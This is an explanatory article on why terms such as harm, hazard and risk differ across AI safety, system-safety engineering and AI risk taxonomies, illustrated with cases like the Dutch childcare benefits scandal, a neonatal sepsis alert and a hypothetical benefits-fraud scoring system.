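# Harms and hazards of AI in society: why there is no agreed vocabulary, and what system safety offers

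## What is the difference between a harm, a hazard and a risk?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software that takes in data and produces predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Governments and companies use such systems to select benefit claims for fraud checks, direct police patrols, steer cars and warn doctors about patients. Some of these uses have harmed people. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used a risk classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. It also discusses the death of a pedestrian hit by Uber's self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

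Researchers, companies and regulators do not use the same terms for such events. Some call a harm what others call a risk, and "hazard" and "incident" each have several meanings. Engineers who work on aircraft, missiles and chemical plants have separated these ideas for longer, and their distinctions are easiest to understand in an example that doesn't involve computers.

### A worker on a roof edge

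*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) uses the example of a construction company repairing a steep house roof with unprotected edges. Before the work starts, the company decides that it wants to prevent the death of a worker. In system safety, the branch of engineering that deals with dangerous states of whole systems, such a death is a loss. A loss is any outcome that a system's stakeholders find unacceptable. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) lists death, injury, damaged reputations, leaked information and failed missions as losses.

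Harm is damage that has already happened to people, groups, rights, property or the environment. A roofer who might break a leg tomorrow has not suffered a harm until the leg breaks.

The hazard comes earlier. On the first morning nobody has fallen, yet a worker who stands beside an unguarded edge is already in a position where one gust of wind or one loose tile is enough. Nancy Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, defines a hazard as a state of the system, or a set of conditions, that will lead to a loss when the worst surrounding conditions join it. She writes the relation as a sum:

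Hazard + Environmental Conditions ⇒ Accident (Loss)

On a calm, dry day the second term is missing and no one is hurt, but the hazard is still there. The sum also separates the wind from the hazard because the company cannot control the wind. Leveson advises engineers to draw a system's boundary around the conditions over which its designers have some control. Rismani and colleagues apply this to the roof, where the company can fence the edges it is repairing but can do nothing about the house next door.

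Leveson rejects the looser but common use of "hazard" to mean anything that could do harm, because almost every state would qualify. An aircraft in flight could crash, for example, but the designer of an air traffic control system cannot keep all aircraft on the ground. She instead defines the hazard as two aircraft being closer together than the minimum separation, a state that the system never needs to be in. By the same reasoning, the hazard for someone working on a roof is being beside an unguarded edge, since the job requires being on the roof.

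*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives the standard engineering definition of risk, which combines the probability that a harm occurs with the severity of that harm. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that a crew has one fall in every 1,000 days of work and that a worker takes 60 days on average to recover from a fall. The risk is then 0.06 days of recovery per day worked. A harness that halves the average recovery time would halve the risk, and so would a ban on wet-weather work that halves the number of falls. Both measures are mitigation, because they make the harm milder or rarer but leave the worker beside an unguarded edge. Elimination removes the hazardous state itself. A fence along the whole edge does this for as long as the fence stands, and doing the job from the ground does it permanently.

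When applied to AI, the word "incident" means an event in which an AI system contributed to harm. But Leveson uses it for an event in which the hazard arose and no loss followed, as when the roofer slips and catches the gutter.

### The same words on a hospital ward

One of the systems Rismani and colleagues studied is a warning system for premature babies, under development in the Netherlands. It uses linear regression, a method that adds up weighted measurements, to estimate how likely an infant is to develop late-onset sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The estimate is meant to come before clinicians suspect sepsis. An alert prompts them to start tests, and a clinician makes the final decision.

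The obvious loss is the death or lasting injury of an infant. A hazard would be that an infant who needs tests for sepsis goes without them. A fast-moving infection is the surrounding condition that turns this hazard into a loss. If the infection is slow, or a nurse happens to notice the child's colour, the hazard causes no harm. The risk depends on how often infants are hurt in this way and how badly.

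Many things can lead to that hazardous state. The model may give a sick infant a low score. The hospital may have set the alert threshold too high, or the alert may appear on a screen that nobody watches at night. Nurses who have dealt with a dozen false alarms may dismiss the next one, and a ward protocol may require them to wait for the senior doctor's round. Testing the model on old patient records would measure only the first of these problems.

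Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to leave causes and components out of the statement of a hazard. Their example is "brake failure", which is a possible cause of a hazard. "The model misses a case" is also a possible cause. An analyst who starts from the model will look for causes in the model, whereas one who starts from an infant not getting needed tests in time has reason to look at the screen, the nurses and the protocol as well. A hazard stated this way also converts easily into a safety constraint, a rule that keeps the system out of the hazardous state. Reversing the condition gives the constraint that every infant who needs tests must get them in time.

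### Why people and institutions count as parts

The ward is an example of a sociotechnical system, meaning an AI system together with the people, organisations and rules that shape its use and effects. Dobbe, who works at Delft University of Technology, uses "AI system" to mean the whole, which he defines as consisting of technical artefacts, human agents and institutions. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) lists users, operators, protocols and work instructions among the parts.

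He wrote that policy brief in response to the International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts published a few days earlier. The report's glossary describes a system as one or more AI models combined with other components, such as user interfaces or content filters. Dobbe considers this only the technical subsystem. He accepts that some risks call for changes to the model, the filters or the interface, but he objects that drawing the boundary there hides other remedies, such as training requirements, new protocols or a ban on a particular use. Using "AI system" for the software and "sociotechnical system" for the whole would easily settle the disagreement over the name, but it is harder to decide where the analysis should stop.

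Whether something is a hazard depends partly on its surroundings. In a building, Leveson explains, an automatic door should open whenever someone requests it, because there may be a fire. On a train, the same door could open between stations while the train is at full speed. Inspecting the door alone therefore could not settle whether it is safe.

Dobbe makes a similar argument about software that predicts where crime will occur. Its developers may adjust the model until its outputs pass a statistical fairness test. If officers still patrol certain neighbourhoods more heavily and use their discretion more harshly there, they will make more arrests, and those arrests become data for the next version of the model. No correction to the outputs breaks that loop, so Dobbe draws the boundary to include where the data come from and where officers use the tool.

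A wide boundary is in tension with Leveson's advice that the boundary should follow control, because a software company does not control how the police patrol. Her answer is that different parties control different parts of the same problem. The designers of a chemical plant can prevent a toxic release, while local government decides how close people may live to the plant and how to evacuate them. On this view, a wide boundary is useful only if somebody with authority over each part joins the analysis. For predictive policing, that means the police force and probably the legislature, and neither is likely to be involved when a vendor tests its model.

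### Where the question comes from

Dobbe's 2022 chapter in the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* addressed what he called a "lack of consensus for diagnosing and eliminating new AI system hazards". He argued that plenty of ethical principles existed by then, but there was little agreement on how to turn them into requirements for building and running a system. He described the new harms as both grave and pernicious. Grave harm is severe and usually visible, such as a death or a wrongful imprisonment. Pernicious harm builds up gradually, falls on many people or is hard for its victims to trace. Dobbe supported his claim about missing consensus with cases and citations, not a survey of practitioners. He proposed borrowing from system safety, above all from Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose work he condensed into seven lessons.

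The idea of designing danger out is older than that discipline. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, traces it to the first safety standards published in the United States, which Carl Hansen compiled in 1914 and which required engineers to define hazards and then find ways to eliminate them by design. The methods that came to dominate after the 1940s had a different starting point, the failure of parts. During the Second World War, as Rausand and Haugen (2020), in *History of Risk Assessment*, recount, the German mathematicians Robert Lusser and Eric Pieruschka worked out the reliability of a system in series, one that works only if every part works. If the parts fail independently, their reliabilities multiply:

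$$R = R_1 \times R_2 \times \dots \times R_n$$

If a machine needs all 100 of its parts to work, and each is 99 per cent reliable, the machine works only about 37 per cent of the time. In 1949 the US military issued a guideline on failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers go through a design part by part and ask how each could fail and with what result. *75 Years of FMEAs* (Barsalou, 2024) found that authors disagree about who invented the method and when. Bell Telephone Laboratories developed fault tree analysis in 1962, and Boeing applied it to the Minuteman missile. This method works backwards from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could produce it.

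System safety developed alongside these methods, in American military aviation and missile programmes. Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, reports that the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966 and blamed most of the accidents on pilots. That explanation could not apply to ballistic missiles, which had no pilots. Within 18 months of the 71 Atlas F missiles entering service, four blew up in their silos during tests. In one silo, the engineers had designed the elevator's counterweights to raise a fuelled missile for firing, and had not considered that a crew might need to lower it again. On the first attempt to do so, the drive failed in the last five feet. The usual practice was "fly-fix-fly", in which engineers investigate each accident and correct its cause before flying again. This was too costly for missiles, and with nuclear weapons it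 was unacceptable. The Air Force published its first system safety specification in 1962, and a standard for the whole Department of Defense followed in 1969.

When Leveson was new to a computer science department, an engineer at Hughes Aircraft phoned her about a "software safety" problem in a torpedo project, and she spent the next thirty years working on software safety. Her central observation, repeated in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), is that software causes losses by doing what its developers intended in circumstances where that is unsafe, rather than by wearing out or breaking as a valve does. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Its sensors produced false signals when the landing legs unfolded, and the software treated them as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. The signals were expected, but the requirements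 had left them out. Machine learning fits this description less neatly, since nobody writes out a trained model's behaviour in advance and its developers can be surprised by it. It is still true for machine learning that checking each part for breakage is not enough, just as it would not have saved the lander. Leveson's alternative is an account of accidents called STAMP, which treats safety as a problem of control.

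### Why the distinction matters in practice

Harms can be counted only after they happen, but a hazard can be found and removed before it causes any. The absence of past harm is weak evidence that no hazard exists. Leveson describes a Titan rocket that left a military satellite in a useless orbit in 1999. The risk analysis covered only problems from earlier launches. Preparing certain software constants had never caused trouble, so that step was rated low risk, yet it was a critical factor in the loss of a satellite worth $800 million and a launcher worth $433 million.

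Learning from past harm works where designs change slowly. Leveson credits it with much of the safety record of commercial aircraft, whose makers are conservative about new technology. AI developers replace their models within months, so the lessons of one version may not apply to the next. Safety changes are also easier to make early in a project. Leveson cites an estimate that engineers make 70 to 90 per cent of the design decisions affecting safety in the earliest phases. The estimate comes from older engineering practice and does not measure AI projects, but the principle is general. For example, a hospital can change an alert protocol more easily before nurses have built their routines around it.

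Removing a hazard also means that the analyst does not have to foresee every way an accident could happen. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* argues that although it is usually impossible to predict every accident scenario in a complex system, analyzing the hazards can still prevent whole classes of accidents. If the roofing company removes the hazard, it does not need to know whether wind, rain or a dropped hammer would have caused the fall.

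Feakins and colleagues put eliminating the hazard first, and reducing the risk second, for cases where the hazard cannot be removed. Their example is a large AI model whose training data include material relevant to chemical or biological weapons. Developers cannot filter all of it out of data on that scale, so they train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add further safeguards and then have to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Dobbe criticises the field's reliance on such measures because choosing mitigation means accepting that some of the risk will stay.

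All of this assumes agreement on what the losses are. Such agreement is easy to reach for a roof or an aircraft, but Rismani and colleagues note that the harms of AI are diverse and contested, with no single view of which outcomes are acceptable. Leveson holds that there is no right or wrong set of hazards, only the set that the stakeholders agree to avoid. Two benefits offices running the same software will look for different dangerous states if one counts undetected fraud as the loss and the other counts the false accusation of a family.

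## Why do people describe AI harms in such different terms?

Published lists of AI risks are hard to compare because they use different words and often list different kinds of thing. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, tried to measure this problem. They set out to collect the existing general classifications of AI risk in one public database.

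### Seventy-four frameworks

On 4 April 2024 the team searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, and seven preprint servers. References, citing papers and experts' suggestions brought the total to 17,288 records. Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts using software that learned from each decision and moved the records most likely to be relevant up the queue. One of their rules was to stop only after 50 irrelevant records in a row, and they had screened 7,945 records when they stopped. The software ranked one key paper several thousand places down, and the reviewers found it only after switching to a different model. They assessed 91 documents in full and kept 43. By December 2025 they had received another 122 recommendations, of which 31 qualified, bringing the total to 74 documents.

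The team copied 1,725 risks out of these documents and sorted them into seven domains with 24 subdomains, such as unfair discrimination, cyberattacks and environmental harm. The average framework covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, the narrowest one and the widest 20. Two average frameworks would share fewer than three subdomains on average if the choices were random (8 × 8 ÷ 24 ≈ 2.7), though the real overlap must be larger because some subjects are popular. More than three quarters of the frameworks cover the failures and limitations of AI systems, while only 7 per cent mention risks from several AI systems interacting. Twenty-seven of the documents never define the type of AI they discuss. Others cover only language models, generative AI or a hypothetical artificial general intelligence, so a warning about "AI" in one list may not apply to the fraud-scoring software in another.

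Seventy-four is a minimum, because the team left out documents in languages other than English and any that covered a single sector or a single category of risk. The total has risen from 43 frameworks when the database opened in August 2024, according to MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). Part of that rise comes from finding older documents, since some of the December 2025 additions date from 2023 and 2024. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) found that frameworks for reducing AI risks are also fragmented and inconsistent in their terms.

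Psychologists speak of a jingle fallacy when people use one name for different things, and a jangle fallacy when they use different names for one thing. Slattery and colleagues use "privacy" to illustrate the jingle fallacy. In one framework it refers to a model leaking sensitive information from its training data, and in another to freedom from government surveillance. A developer can try to fix the leak by changing the model, but surveillance depends on who runs the system and what the law allows them to do.

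Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) give an example of the second in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*. They compared how seven frameworks describe the leak of personal data. IBM calls it "revealing personal information in output", the closest entry from the US standards institute NIST is "Data Privacy", and a World Wide Web Consortium vocabulary uses "Unauthorised Data Disclosure". Eticas, the auditing company where the three work, had used "PII leakage" (for personally identifiable information), but broadened and renamed the entry in the latest version of its taxonomy.

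The frameworks also assign blame differently. Slattery and colleagues could code 1,480 of the risks by cause. Authors attributed 42 per cent to AI systems and 38 per cent to humans, and the remaining fifth either arose from the interaction of the two or had no clear cause. These figures describe how people write about risk, because the coders deliberately followed the authors' wording, usually with one person coding each risk. Discrimination against women by a hiring model counts as AI-caused if an author writes that the model discriminates, but as human-caused if the author writes that a company trained the model on biased records. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators might address the human-caused share with training requirements and the AI-caused share with technical standards. The shares would be a weak basis for policy, since rewording the lists would change them.

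### Separate communities

Much of the variety comes from research communities that grew up around different worries. Fairness researchers ask which groups a system treats worse. One of their categories is allocative harm, which *Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024) describes as marginalised people missing out on opportunities, resources or information. Researchers on catastrophic risk use a much higher threshold of severity. Feakins and colleagues quote a definition of catastrophic harm as "large-scale devastation of a specific severity". The Dutch families wrongly accused of benefits fraud are a central case for fairness researchers but may not appear in an analysis of catastrophic risk.

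This separation has caused the most confusion over the word "safety". In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that AI researchers confuse safety with alignment, the effort to make systems pursue the goals and values that people intend. Safety engineers treat intended behaviour as a requirement, and a system that meets all its requirements can still hurt someone. In her example, a self-driving car is required to move into the correct lane before a turn. The safety rule is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user to brake, accelerate or swerve harder than a set limit. A team that treats safety as alignment would test whether the car makes its turn as intended and might never write the safety rule.

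"Security" is no clearer. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that some people use "AI security" to mean protecting AI systems from cyberattack, and others to mean the effect of advanced AI on national security. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counts malicious use as a safety matter. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) links this broad use of "safety" to the separate histories of the two fields, noting that AI safety began with concern about controlling a future general intelligence.

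Attempts to clarify the boundary between safety and security have put it in different places. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* assigns unintended harm to safety. Khlaaf defines safety as protecting the surroundings from the system, and security as protecting the system from its surroundings. If a criminal clones a voice to rob a pensioner, the harm falls outside safety by the first definition because it is intended, but inside safety by Khlaaf's because the system harms its surroundings.

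### Sorting by different things

Even people who share a concern may classify risks by different properties. Slattery and colleagues found that some frameworks classify risks by how, when or why they arise, while others classify them by outcome. A category like "unintentional, after deployment" describes how a harm arose but not who gets hurt, while "loss of privacy" describes only the outcome. They tried to build a single scheme but could not, so they used two taxonomies, one for causes and one for outcomes, each adapted from an earlier scheme.

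According to Galdon Clavell and colleagues, IBM arranges risks by stage of the development lifecycle and a Chinese standards committee arranges them by source, while another project extracted 314 risk types from regulations and company policies. Among the frameworks that entered the Repository in December 2025, one sorts risks by the user's intent, the scientific field and the surroundings affected, and another describes catastrophic risks by seven attributes. A third divides the risks of language models into inherent risks and malicious use, and puts toxic output under malicious use. Slattery and colleagues' own scheme groups toxic content with discrimination, in a separate domain from malicious actors, so totals for "malicious use" under the two schemes would cover different sets of events.

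Hutiri and colleagues found existing taxonomies difficult to harmonise when they used categories from five of them to label 35 incidents involving synthetic speech from 2019 to 2023. In several incidents, callers used artificial voices to report bogus bomb threats, and police responded by closing schools or forcing their way into people's homes. The categories left it unclear whether a deceived police officer who breaks down a door is a victim or one of those responsible. One taxonomy also treats impersonation as a form of fraud, but the impersonators in the 35 incidents were often trolling or trying to influence an election. Hutiri and colleagues wrote a new taxonomy, organised by how people are exposed to the speech generator and by the motives of those who make and deploy it.

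### Lists for different users

When existing lists of harms fit poorly, people usually write a new one, which often makes sense for their purposes. MLCommons, an industry association that develops AI benchmarks, wanted categories for testing chatbots. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) reports that the developers judged the existing taxonomies unsuitable and spent ten weeks on their own. They then compared it with 17 others and found similar categories in them. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a small program for filtering text, based on the association's later list of 12 categories. The program's developers merged the 12 into seven so that every category would have enough training examples, and broadened one of them to cover more kinds of bad advice. Their divisions between types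 of harm therefore depended partly on how much data was available.

People who record incidents need labels that they can apply to a news story. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) traces many general taxonomies to this need, and adds that most taxonomies exist only in research papers, without the linked data formats that would let software match one list's terms to another's. Auditors need categories that they can turn into tests, and Galdon Clavell and colleagues complain that almost all frameworks stop at naming risks. Using published results for an older OpenAI model, GPT-4-0314, they show how much a finding depends on the test. The model had been given email addresses, and it disclosed them in 0 per cent of trials when the prompt contained no example of such a disclosure, 51 per cent after one example and 84 per cent after three. Two auditors could therefore agree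 on what "PII leakage" means and still report opposite findings.

Eticas sells audits and does not publish most of its grading thresholds, so it has a commercial interest in the claim that lists alone are not enough. Still, the costs of fragmentation that the three describe are plausible. A regulator cannot easily compare two auditors' reports, and a client cannot tell how much an audit has covered.

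### Disagreement about what counts as harm

Better coordination could remove some of these differences, but others concern values. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Javed, 2026) argues that no agreed list of harms exists and that authors rarely define harm precisely. It lists more than 66 types of harm and ties its categories to eleven ethical theories. The number of theories may explain why agreement is hard to reach. For example, people who judge actions by their effects on welfare and people who judge them by rights will disagree about whether secret surveillance is harmful if it never leads to measurable damage.

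Official definitions differ in the same way. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for committees drafting safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. This definition does not mention rights. Hutiri and colleagues describe a taxonomy for labelling entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases. It lists human rights violations alongside physical injury and financial loss. Another incident collection also counts damage to the reputation or finances of the organisation running the system. Some authors even count the AI as a possible victim, and Slattery and colleagues found the welfare and rights of AI systems in 3 per cent of frameworks.

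### Four meanings of "hazard"

"Hazard" is the best example of these causes working together, because each community has adapted the word to its own task. Leveson reserves it for dangerous states of the whole system. ISO/IEC define it more broadly as a "potential source of harm", and use "hazardous situation" for circumstances in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. In the earlier roof example, the unguarded edge is the hazard in the ISO/IEC sense, and the worker standing next to it is in a hazardous situation. Leveson's "hazard" is therefore close to the standards' "hazardous situation", and engineers from the two traditions can translate between the terms fairly easily.

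Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023), at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, use "hazard" in a way that is harder to translate. In *AI Hazard Management*, they found the ISO/IEC definition too abstract for AI, and the car industry's definition, which concerns malfunctions, unsuitable for software that learns its behaviour from data. They took the term "intended functionality" from a newer standard for road vehicles and defined AI hazards as the underlying causes of a system's inability to maintain it. Their list has 24 entries, including incorrect data labels, discriminatory bias in the data, insufficient documentation and data drift, in which the data a system receives in use come to differ from the data it learned from. For each entry they record the stage at which it arises, whether it is technical, socio-technical or procedural, and whether it belongs to the software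 or to its wider application. Developers go through the list at every stage, discard irrelevant entries, set a limit for each remaining hazard and document what they did to stay within it.

Schnitzer and colleagues illustrated the method on software that detects a type of electrical fault in power grids that can start wildfires. They simulated the method's use by interviewing the project's lead data scientist and domain expert for four hours, and worked through four of the 24 hazards. They ruled out discriminatory bias immediately because the data contained only voltages and currents. To address robustness, they described what the developers would do if the model performed badly on noisy measurements. They conclude that the case showed the framework's effectiveness, but it showed only that someone can follow the steps. They did not compare the grid software with a version built without the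 method.

Leveson and Thomas would reject nearly the whole list because they keep causes out of the statement of a hazard. They also advise analysts to limit themselves to about seven to ten hazards for an entire system. But the use of "hazard" to mean a root cause has spread beyond Siemens. Feakins and colleagues note that work on the most capable models treats goal misspecification (giving a system the wrong goal) as a well-established hazard.

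In chatbot benchmarks, "hazard" refers to kinds of content. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from MLCommons, tests how well a chatbot resists prompts in 12 "hazard categories", including violent crimes, hate, defamation and specialised advice on health, money, law or elections. MLCommons' earlier version defined a hazard much as ISO/IEC do, as a source or situation with a potential for harm, and gave unsafe advice from a model as an example. The 2025 version sorts the 12 categories into three groups, whose descriptions call physical hazards "threats" and the others "risks". Khlaaf had complained two years earlier that AI researchers use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably. The *International AI Safety Report* instead defines a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm, and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, has its own definition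 for reporting purposes.

### One benefits decision

Suppose a benefits office uses a machine-learning model to score claims for likely fraud. A mother who has just changed jobs gets a high score because her income record is out of date. Office rules require the caseworker to suspend every claim that scores above a threshold until the claimant sends proof of income. The letter asking for proof goes to an old address, and after three months without payment she is behind with the rent. This example shows how the choice of definition guides an investigation.

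| Meaning of "hazard" | The hazard in this case | Where the investigator starts |
|---|---|---|
| State of the whole system (Leveson and Thomas) | The office withholds payment from an eligible family | The suspension rule, the letter and the appeal route |
| Potential source of harm (ISO/IEC) | The scoring software, or the power to suspend payments | An inventory of everything that could hurt a claimant |
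| Root cause of a failure to work as intended (Schnitzer and colleagues) | Outdated income data or incorrect fraud labels | The data and the team that trained the model |
| Category of dangerous content (Ghosh and colleagues) | None, because the software produced a score and no text | Nowhere, since the benchmark tests only chatbots |

Leveson and Thomas state a hazard as a system, an unsafe condition and a link to the losses. Here the system is the benefits office, the unsafe condition is that it withholds payment from an eligible family, and the losses are the family's income and perhaps its home. The office could prevent that condition without changing the model, by having a caseworker check the evidence before suspending a claim. The root-cause investigator would update the income records and retrain the model. That would have helped this mother, but the next family to get a wrong score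 for any reason would still lose its payments. The system-state investigator can also go wrong, because if the model stays inaccurate, caseworkers will have to check many false alarms.

An investigator using the ISO/IEC definition would first have to decide whether anything in the case counts as harm. Rent arrears are not an injury and not obviously damage to property, and a false suspicion of fraud is certainly neither. Under a strict reading, the investigator could conclude that there was no harm unless the mother fell ill.

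A deeper problem with the root-cause sense is that someone must decide what the system is intended to do. If the office wants software that flags people with irregular incomes, and the software does so accurately, nothing has failed, so there is no hazard in this sense. Schnitzer and colleagues' approach can avoid this result, since they would include fair treatment in the intended functionality of a tool that screens job applicants. But the protection then depends on whoever writes the specification, so Khlaaf's objection to equating safety with alignment also applies here.

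These meanings of "hazard" could be used together, because Leveson and Thomas look for causes at a later step, where a list like that of Schnitzer and colleagues would be useful. But people can misunderstand each other if they don't say which meaning they intend. A supplier could honestly report that it had found and treated every hazard, and the office could take this to mean that no eligible family will lose its payments.

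### What developers list and what goes wrong

A developer who writes down a model's risks also has to choose what to include. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined those choices in 461,181 model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models, downloaded from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2024. Only 64,116 of the cards, or 14 per cent, had a section on risks, and in 52,983 of these the developer had left the default template unfilled. Rao and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o and manual checks to extract 2,863 distinct risks from the cards. They compared how often developers mention each category of risk with how often it appears in an earlier version of the Repository, which reflects researchers' concerns, and in 869 cases of recorded harm from the AI Incident Database.

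Developers concentrate on what they can observe while building a model. Discrimination and toxic content make up 44 per cent of the risks they mention, and system failures and limitations another 37 per cent. Together, these two categories account for 51 per cent of recorded incidents. The largest gap is in malicious use, which makes up 22 per cent of incidents but only 4 per cent of developers' mentions. Most of those incidents involve fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, as when criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. Researchers come closer, with malicious use making up 17 per cent of the risks they mention. But misinformation makes up only 6 per cent of their risks, compared with 13 per cent of incidents, while socioeconomic and environmental harm makes up 18 per cent of their risks and 4 per cent of incidents.

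This comparison does not prove that researchers worry too much about society or that developers are careless about crime. The incidents come from news reports, and journalists are more likely to cover a deepfake scam than a slow decline in the quality of jobs. Rao and colleagues regard the researchers' attention to slow harms as forward-looking. The comparison also matches shares of written mentions with shares of events, and 62 per cent of the models on Hugging Face are language models, whereas the incidents involve systems ranging from image search to warehouse robots. The gap in malicious use is harder to explain in these ways, because it is more than fivefold and the scams depend on abilities that developers know their models have.

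Some developers did see part of the danger but described it too vaguely to be useful. One card for a text-to-video model lists the risk "outputs realistic faces". The phrase could refer to the Canadian scam, a faked endorsement by a politician or a harmless film, and a reader can't judge from it how likely or serious the harm would be. Rao and colleagues conclude that a risk description should state at least the situation and context in which the harm might occur.

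## Which kinds of harm do the main classifications distinguish?

The main classifications of AI harm draw on research papers, incident reports and ethical theory. The choice of material affects which harms a classification includes.

### Categories from research

Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made an early list that others have built on. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, described 21 risks from language models, the programs behind chatbots. They wrote mainly for organisations that develop or study such models. Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022), in *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, published a revised version, which drew on workshops at DeepMind and a wide review of literature. It has six areas:

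- discrimination, hate speech and exclusion
- information hazards
- false or misleading information
- malicious uses
- problems in human-computer interaction, such as trusting a chatbot too much because it seems human
- environmental and socioeconomic harms

"Information hazards" covers models that leak or correctly guess private or sensitive information, which is yet another meaning of "hazard". Weidinger and colleagues separated observed risks from anticipated ones. They counted stereotyping as observed because researchers had found that the language model GPT-3 likened "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23 per cent of test cases. The list leaves out harm done while making a model, such as poor working conditions for the people who label its data.

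A list of harms from language models is of limited use for checking software that ranks job applicants or recognises faces. In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) looked for categories that would fit any algorithmic system. They recorded every kind of harm described in 172 articles and frameworks, mostly from computing research, and grouped them into five types. The classification is mainly for product developers who know little about harms.

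Allocative harm occurs when marginalised people miss out on opportunities or resources, for example when a system ranks men's CVs above women's. Representational harm occurs when a system reinforces beliefs that place some social groups below others, even if nobody loses a job or money. Shelby and colleagues give the example of a 2013 finding that searches for first names common among Black people brought up more adverts containing the word "arrest" than searches for names common among white people.

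Quality-of-service harm means that a system works worse for some groups than for others. In one test, speech recognition systems had a word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. People who are misunderstood by these systems have to change how they talk or stop using them.

Interpersonal harm occurs when systems damage relations between people or communities. It includes loss of privacy or control, and violence that technology makes easier. In one case, a woman left a controlling partner, who then began to appear wherever she was. When her car's air conditioning switched off as she drove, she called customer support and learned that a second person was connected through the car's app. Societal harm affects knowledge, culture, politics, the economy or the environment, as when automated trading contributes to a market crash.

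Some of these five types are better defined than others. Fairness researchers had already settled on the terms allocative, representational and quality-of-service harm, and 35 of the 169 codes went into those three types. The other 134 went into interpersonal and societal harm, so these two types cover very different harms. For example, a collision caused by a self-driving car counts as interpersonal harm because the type includes damage to health. Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that their sources leave out the work of community campaigners and mostly reflect European worldviews. They also warn that practitioners who rely on a list may stop imagining harms that are not on it.

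Slattery and colleagues built the Repository's taxonomy of outcomes starting from the DeepMind list. Six of its seven domains correspond closely to Weidinger's areas: discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious actors and misuse, human-computer interaction, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. The seventh, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", includes unreliable systems, systems whose decisions nobody can explain, and AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones. Slattery and colleagues want developers, regulators and auditors to use the taxonomy's 24 subdomains as a checklist. Some of these, such as "governance failure" and competition between developers, are causes rather than harms.

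### Categories from recorded incidents

People who record incidents first have to decide whether AI harmed anyone. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) proposes a four-part test, which requires (1) an entity, such as a person, company or place, that experienced (2) actual or potential harm (3) directly linked to the behaviour of (4) an AI system. Hoffmann and Frase, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), developed the framework after a year of labelling about 100 cases from the AI Incident Database. They intend it for organisations that track incidents and want to compare their data.

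Two crashes show how the test works. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had not applied its brakes after a maintenance check. Hoffmann and Frase do not count this as AI harm, because the train's AI did not contribute to the crash. They do count the death in Tempe, because the Uber car's model was poor at classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians and recognised the woman too late.

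The framework then divides harm into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm is material, so a third party can observe and verify it. The suggested categories are bodily harm, financial loss, and damage to infrastructure, property or nature. Intangible harm cannot be observed directly. Its suggested categories are detrimental content, biased treatment, and violations of privacy, human or civil rights, and democratic norms. The Dutch benefits scandal involved both kinds, because families fell into debt and the model treated a second nationality as a sign of fraud.

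Hoffmann and Frase separated tangible from intangible harm because their annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one case, an automatic camera at a Scottish football club kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would say the fans were disappointed, and others would say that the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress. The division is based on how easy a harm is to verify, not how serious it is. In CSET's version for the AI Incident Database, a scraped knee counts as tangible harm and a violation of civil liberties as intangible harm.

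A second incident collection, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository, led to a list for the general public. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, argue that existing lists serve officials and developers and neglect journalists, campaigners and ordinary citizens. More than 25 volunteers worked on the new one, drawing on over 1,500 incidents and issues as well as on earlier taxonomies and human rights charters. They arrived at nine types of harm:

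- autonomy
- physical
- psychological
- reputational
- financial and business
- human rights and civil liberties
- societal and cultural
- political and economic
- environmental

These categories contain 69 specific harms, from addiction to electronic waste. The volunteers tested the list by labelling 39 incidents over nine rounds, changing definitions wherever their answers differed. Nobody outside the group had tried the list when they published it, so they had not yet shown that the public would find it easy to use.

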